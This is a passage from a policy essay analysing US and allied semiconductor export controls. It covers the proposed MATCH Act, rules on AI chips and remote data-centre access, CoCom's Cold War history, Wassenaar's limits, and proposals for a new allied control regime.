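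5. If officials can't certify full alignment, Commerce must extend US controls to equipment from the countries that have not complied.

For the last step, Commerce could use the FDPR, a zero de minimis threshold, or a test based on whether a product contains chips that American technology presumably helped to design or make. It could also restrict American components that toolmakers already need. Servicing any covered item in the listed factories would require a licence, which would address the gap Wolf predicted in 2023. An ally that later adopted all the controls could get the American ones lifted, but Commerce would have to restore them if the ally weakened its own. The act would expire after five years.

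The bill's stated aims are to close gaps between American and allied controls, reduce evasion and create "a level global playing field". Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation made a similar case at the November 2025 hearing. He called the existing mismatch the "worst of both worlds" because American companies lose revenue while China still gets the technology.

On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export-control bills that included limits on chipmaking equipment. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said in *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* that the bills would strengthen America's technological edge and make it harder for China to exploit gaps. Industry had already raised concerns about new limits on tools, and Bloomberg Law, in *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China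 Gain Steam in US House* (2026), expected the White House to object as well. Baumgartner, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed attaching the measure to a larger House bill. Any version that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends.

If the MATCH Act works, it would partly address Wolf's concern about unilateral controls by preventing Dutch and Japanese companies from collecting the income that American companies give up. It also limits the controls to five years, which fits with his view that they become less effective over time. But Wolf has warned that extraterritorial rules cause unnecessary friction among allies. He would rather have governments share information and follow common licensing policies, so that no country appears to have legal control over another's decisions. The bill's fallback would give the United States that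 kind of control over Dutch and Japanese exports.

Estevez told The Wire China that he was "not a big fan" of the bill because imposing the FDPR across the board takes away an official's ability to negotiate. In his experience, the Dutch and Japanese came around to the American view several times. He also had to consider what else Washington wanted from those governments and how hard he could push them without causing damage elsewhere.

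His account of those negotiations complicates the objection. The other governments always knew he could use the FDPR, which added to his bargaining power. He added that some countries preferred that Washington invoke the rule rather than negotiate, "because then they could blame us for why they weren't selling". The MATCH Act would be convenient for such governments for the same reason.

The bill also leaves eight months for talks, and the threat behind them would be more credible because Congress would have made it compulsory. But the bill removes the power to settle for less. Estevez could accept Dutch controls on some machines and leave others uncontrolled in return for cooperation elsewhere. Under Baumgartner's text, allied controls must have the same practical effect as the American ones, and a partial deal would still trigger the fallback. That is a serious loss if the partial deals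 of 2023 were about as much as allies would accept. McGuire counters that years of negotiation have still left significant gaps, so the freedom to compromise has had drawbacks too.

### AI chips in third countries

Washington also uses its reach over foreign-made goods to control where American-designed AI chips go after they leave the factory, which is usually in Asia. Estevez said that BIS's roughly 175 enforcement officers could not stop people from legally exporting a foreign-made chip to one country and then smuggling it to another. Two rules were meant to curb this smuggling by placing conditions on buyers outside China.

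Estevez still defends the method of the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme from his last days in office, although he disliked some of the details. As he described it, once a country had reached an agreement with the United States, a vetted company there could buy more chips than it was likely to need in a short time if it met standards for cybersecurity, physical security and remote access. Large American cloud companies had separate rules. He said the main parts of the rule were not meant to reduce the number of chips going to the Middle East or other restricted countries.

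The Trump administration never enforced the rule, but Estevez was correct when he told The Wire China that it was "still on the books". The November 2026 rule later replaced it.

Before the November rule, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could rent time on the same chip in a foreign data centre. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS will review applications case by case. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face future restrictions. The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

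This partly solves the software problem that Wolf raised in 2023. An AI model may have no American component that would bring it under an FDPR, but a company training a large model needs many chips, most of which are American designs. The rule cannot control a model this way if a Chinese company trains it on Huawei chips.

Months before the rule, Estevez called remote access a riskier problem than smuggling and wanted the government to close the gap. The rule's main purpose is to close that gap, but he spoke too early to judge how BIS went about it.

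The second part of the November rule is closer to the Diffusion Rule because it depends on the destination. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It applies only to these five countries, whereas the Diffusion Rule covered the whole world and let countries get easier access through an agreement. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

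Companies headquartered in the United States don't need the new licence for these five countries if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud company must apply for a licence to import chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. BIS can argue that it has more influence over American companies and can check on them more easily. But Wolf warned in 2024 that allies will not adopt a control whose only purpose is to help American industry, and that Washington must convince them that its rules protect a shared security interest. The exemption makes that harder, even if BIS chose these countries only because of diversion.

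## Can allies coordinate as they did in the Cold War?

Wolf would prefer that allied governments adopt the same controls under their own laws than that the United States regulate their exports. Western governments had a similar arrangement for 45 years through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). In 2022, Wolf called for a successor that could deal with China.

### How CoCom worked

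The United States and its allies set up CoCom in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members included Japan and most NATO countries, and a related body, ChinCom, covered China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a Texas National Security Review study of CoCom, explains that CoCom never had a treaty because some members wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

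Members met regularly in Paris to negotiate common lists of restricted goods, such as computers, telecoms systems and metalworking machines. All members had to agree to any change, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others for an exception, arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to have a military use. Any of them could object, so each government had a say in its allies' individual exports as well as in the lists.

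It's hard to tell how much this slowed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that the controls contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the US lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These figures are hard to reconcile, and both came from a department that favoured strict controls. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb foreign technology mattered more than CoCom.

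The exceptions also grew during the détente of the 1970s, when members, including the United States, asked for thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, and the machines probably improved Soviet missile guidance.

In the best-known case, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines without asking for approval, in violation of CoCom's rules. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. US investigators uncovered the sales in 1987. Toshiba had turned the Soviets down earlier, but reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling them similar equipment. France defended its companies' sales partly by saying that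 CoCom "did not work very well".

This was backfilling, even though the allies shared a control list and an enemy. CoCom relied on each member to police its own companies, and a company that thought its rivals were cheating had a reason to cheat too. But the scandal also led Japan, under pressure from its allies, to strengthen its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025). Japan used the same act to control chipmaking tools in 2023.

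### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement is weaker

CoCom closed in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, has 42 members, including Russia. They share a list of controlled exports, but each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are on the list, for instance, but that did not oblige the Netherlands to keep them from China.

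Under its founding document, Wassenaar will not be "directed against any state or group of states". Changes need consensus, so adding a new item can take up to three years even in good conditions. Russia can block its own expulsion, and Wolf told the Senate in 2023 that Russia appeared to be blocking most allied efforts to update the arrangement.

Russia also belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, which it was chairing when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as CSIS notes, so it has no veto over Wassenaar's list, which is the one that covers chips. In the same testimony, Wolf mistakenly said that China belonged only to the Australia Group.

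### What allied laws allow

Wolf's larger worry was that most allies could not copy the American controls even if they wanted to. He called their export control systems "time capsules" from 1996 and testified that, with rare exceptions, their laws covered only items on a regime's list and activities that help make weapons of mass destruction.

CSIS checked this country by country in March 2025:

| Government | Can it control items that no regime lists? | Does it have a list of restricted buyers? |
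|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, on public-security grounds under an EU regulation; it has done so for chipmaking tools since 2023 | No |
| Germany | Yes; it added some chipmaking tools in July 2024 | No |
| Japan | Yes; it announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking tool in 2023 | Yes, mainly for weapons of mass destruction, with a military list planned |
| South Korea | Probably, since an August 2024 amendment, if a group of countries adopts the control; it had not done so | Yes, based on UN sanctions |
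| Taiwan | Yes; it requires licences for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment going to China | Yes |

Wolf's claim was too strong on listed goods. The Dutch and Japanese governments acted within months of his testimony, using laws they already had. With its 2023 regulation, the Netherlands controlled items outside Wassenaar on its own, although CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from spring 2026, claims that neither country can do this.

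Wolf was closer to the truth about buyers, end uses and services. None of these governments restricts its citizens from helping China make advanced chips in the way the United States does, at least through export-control law. None has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule either. After Japan restricted exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, for example, Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries there.

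Some of these gaps come from how governments choose to read their laws. The United States justified its limits on services by arguing that help with advanced chips could support weapons of mass destruction. EU countries can also control services that support such weapons, but they don't count help with chip production as that kind of support. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments used existing powers to impose restrictions they had previously thought would need new legislation.

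But some legal obstacles remain even when a government is willing. German officials said they can single out a country only through sanctions, and EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state. The EU also can't order its members to restrict chip exports.

### The proposal for a new regime

In May 2022, Wolf and Emily Weinstein, a research fellow at CSET, proposed a fifth export control regime to operate alongside the existing four in *COCOM's daughter?*, an article for the trade journal WorldECR. Its members would be a core group of "techno-democracies", though the article left open which countries those were. European and Pacific allies would both need to take part.

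The regime would control items that Russia and its allies kept the older regimes from covering. It would also deal with four newer problems: China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, insecure supply chains, the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights, and Chinese and Russian policies that turn civilian technology to military use.

Wolf and Weinstein thought trying to do all of this at once would fail. They suggested that willing governments first put their existing controls on Russia into a common document, then agree on a charter, and quickly adopt one new control to show that the regime worked. The most likely choice was a shared rule on unlisted items for countries under arms embargoes, including China. It would apply when the exporter knew or had been told that the use or user was military.

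This is a sensible place to start because several governments already had a version of the rule. But it would have been much narrower than the October 2022 chip controls, which applied to all of China, including civilian buyers.

Members would have to give their export agencies enough legal power and money. In return, trade among them would become easier, and most US extraterritorial controls would not apply to their exports. Washington had just made this offer to countries that joined its controls on Russia.

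In his 2023 testimony, Wolf turned the conditions of membership into ten standards, which he hoped the G7 would announce that year. Allies would need them even if they never founded a regime:

1. Agencies have the powers, resources and penalties needed to act together on both old and new security problems.
2. They can quickly control unlisted items, end uses, named buyers and particular countries, including for strategic reasons.
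3. They have enough money and staff.
4. Governments coordinate licensing policy and share declassified intelligence.
5. They share information about enforcement.
6. Policy and enforcement officials within each government work closely together.
7. Members reduce unnecessary restrictions on trade with each other.
8. They don't use controls purely to protect their own industries.
9. They consult technical experts so that rules are clear and accurate.
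10. They help companies to comply.

Under the fourth standard, governments would work toward the same licensing policy, but each would still decide its own cases. Wolf thought this should be enough to prevent backfilling, and he did not want to bring back CoCom's review of individual exports.

He was therefore willing to keep the national discretion that makes Wassenaar weak. Two governments can adopt the same list and treat license applications differently. Japan's 2023 controls, for example, lacked the presumption of denial that Washington applied to most advanced chips for China. CoCom's review might have caught such differences, but CoCom allowed thousands of exceptions, which suggests that members would not have used the review strictly for long.

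### Why would an ally join?

Wolf listed and replied to nine objections that he and Weinstein had heard since the article came out. One was that countries had no incentive to join, and some foreign commentators had said their countries would do better to let the United States restrict its own companies and take the sales those companies lost. Wolf called this "not a principled response", but that doesn't answer the commentators' argument, which was about their countries' interests.

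He also pointed to the benefits of easier trade and market access, and criticized the Biden administration for not discussing such "carrots" in public. But less paperwork on trade with allies wouldn't make up for the sales that members would lose in China, which provided 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024.

Relief from US extraterritorial rules is a stronger incentive, but only for a country that expects Washington to apply them. So Wolf's best incentive depends on a tool he wants the United States to use sparingly. The Biden administration also gave up some of this incentive when it exempted Dutch and Japanese tools from its December 2024 rule while it was still asking both governments for stronger controls.

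The threat behind the offer can also fail. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions on the Soviet Union to companies in Europe that were helping to build a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to fulfil their contracts anyway.

Wolf took the risk of Chinese retaliation more seriously. He called it a legitimate concern, but said that all export controls have economic costs and that governments accept them for higher principles. That answer doesn't address how unevenly the costs fall. In 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, which makes older types of chips, partly because of American pressure. China's retaliation disrupted supply chains and shut Honda plants in Mexico, according to CSIS's 2026 commentary. A regime could make it harder for Beijing to single out one government, because all the members would have decided together.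 But none of the ten standards commits members to help one that China punishes.

Other critics said that agreement on general principles doesn't last, so separate deals on each technology and country are better. Wolf accepted such deals for the near term and expected a regime's mandate to evolve as its members worked together. CoCom's history offers some support for both views. It outlasted the Soviet Union, but its discipline weakened whenever relations with Moscow improved.

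US policy has also shifted. In 2025, the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, then allowed it again within months, reportedly in exchange for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. An ally that had accepted losses to match the restriction would have had good reason to regret it.

Wolf's weakest reply was to the suspicion that the United States is protecting its own companies. He said that Washington could "easily" address this in its messaging and outreach to allies. Messaging won't do much if the policy itself favors US companies, as the exemption for them in the November 2026 chip rule seems to. Wolf's own argument makes the suspicion harder to answer, because he also told Congress that allied controls would remove a disadvantage for American companies. The eighth standard would at least require governments to explain the security purpose of each control. But the proposed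 regime would also cover supply chains and economic dominance, where Wolf and Weinstein admitted that it would be difficult to separate security from protectionism.

### Does the Russia coalition carry over to China?

The main precedent for the new regime was the allied response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and 37 partners restricted exports to Russia, including ordinary commercial chips and aircraft parts. Wolf and Weinstein, writing only a few weeks later, concluded that the allies had proved they "can and will change their export control laws" to cover items outside the existing regimes.

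Wolf's testimony a year later makes that look too optimistic. He said that most allies had to fit the new controls into their sanctions laws because their export laws were too narrow even for responding to an invasion. The coalition showed that governments could move quickly in an emergency, but it did not give them permanent powers to use against China.

South Korea stayed out of the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, but joined the much larger effort in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This suggests that the invasion itself mattered a great deal. Wolf and Weinstein acknowledged that few issues are as clear as one country invading another, and that China would be far more complicated.

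The 2023 Dutch and Japanese controls show that allies can agree without a war. But the deal involved only three governments and covered specific tools, and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules named China as their target.

Lind and Mastanduno think coordination will be harder than it was under CoCom, although the United States and its closest partners still hold most of the key technology. The Soviet Union was an immediate military threat to most CoCom members, while the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China. The Warsaw Pact countries accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China also supplies most of the world's output of several critical minerals and can withhold them.

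The trade comparison is the most damaging to Wolf's proposal. CoCom's members quarrelled over a market most of them could do without. A Dutch or South Korean government that joined a regime against China would risk far more, to counter a danger it may not see as Washington does.

Lind and Mastanduno therefore advise against a formal regime. They argue that it would force countries to choose sides, and that some might refuse. They also think Wolf and Weinstein's mandate is too broad, because CoCom held together best in the 1960s, when its members kept to a narrow list of militarily significant goods.

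But some of their evidence supports a regime. They note that CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with one government at a time, which gives Chinese companies warning. Japan and the Netherlands announced their tool controls in March 2023, but the rules didn't take effect until July and September. China's imports of chipmaking equipment in June and July came to $5 billion, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A small group with a short list could eliminate that delay without also taking on human rights and supply chains.

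The Russia precedent would apply best if China attacked Taiwan. Wolf wanted allied governments to have the necessary powers ready for that case, which is a good argument for his second standard even if no one creates a regime.

### What happened to Estevez's top priority

Estevez took up the idea soon after he became head of BIS. At an Atlantic Council event on 25 May 2022, he called a new export control regime his long-term "top priority", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce 'Dedicated' to Building New Export Control Regime, Head of BIS Says*. He wanted to build it from the 37 countries working with Washington on Russia and "whoever else wants to join that club". It would aim to keep allied technology out of China's military-civil fusion programme, and he thought it could also help coordinate the response to an invasion of Taiwan.

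Less than five months later, his agency issued the October 2022 chip rule unilaterally. The narrower deal with the Dutch and Japanese followed in 2023.

In September 2024, BIS came closer to offering the reward that Wolf and Weinstein had proposed. It placed new controls on quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking tools and other items, and created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. The exception lets exporters send these items without individual licences to countries that BIS recognises as having equivalent controls. A country can qualify for some items and not others, and it doesn't have to join anything or name China as a target.

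Governments had already begun to adopt similar lists. German officials told CSIS that Germany added its chipmaking tools that July to align with the American controls. Japan restricted some advanced chip technologies in September, and the Dutch added quantum and semiconductor items in October. Officials call this informal approach "Wassenaar minus one" because it excludes Russia. It avoids the Russian veto, but each government still decides which licences to grant and can drop a control when it likes.

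Estevez left office in January 2025 without building the regime he had promised, and none appears to exist as of December 2026. Wolf asked Congress in 2023 to fund a senior official to work full-time on persuading allies. By spring 2026, according to CSIS, BIS had restricted staff travel to Wassenaar, cut back contact with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated the earlier deals.
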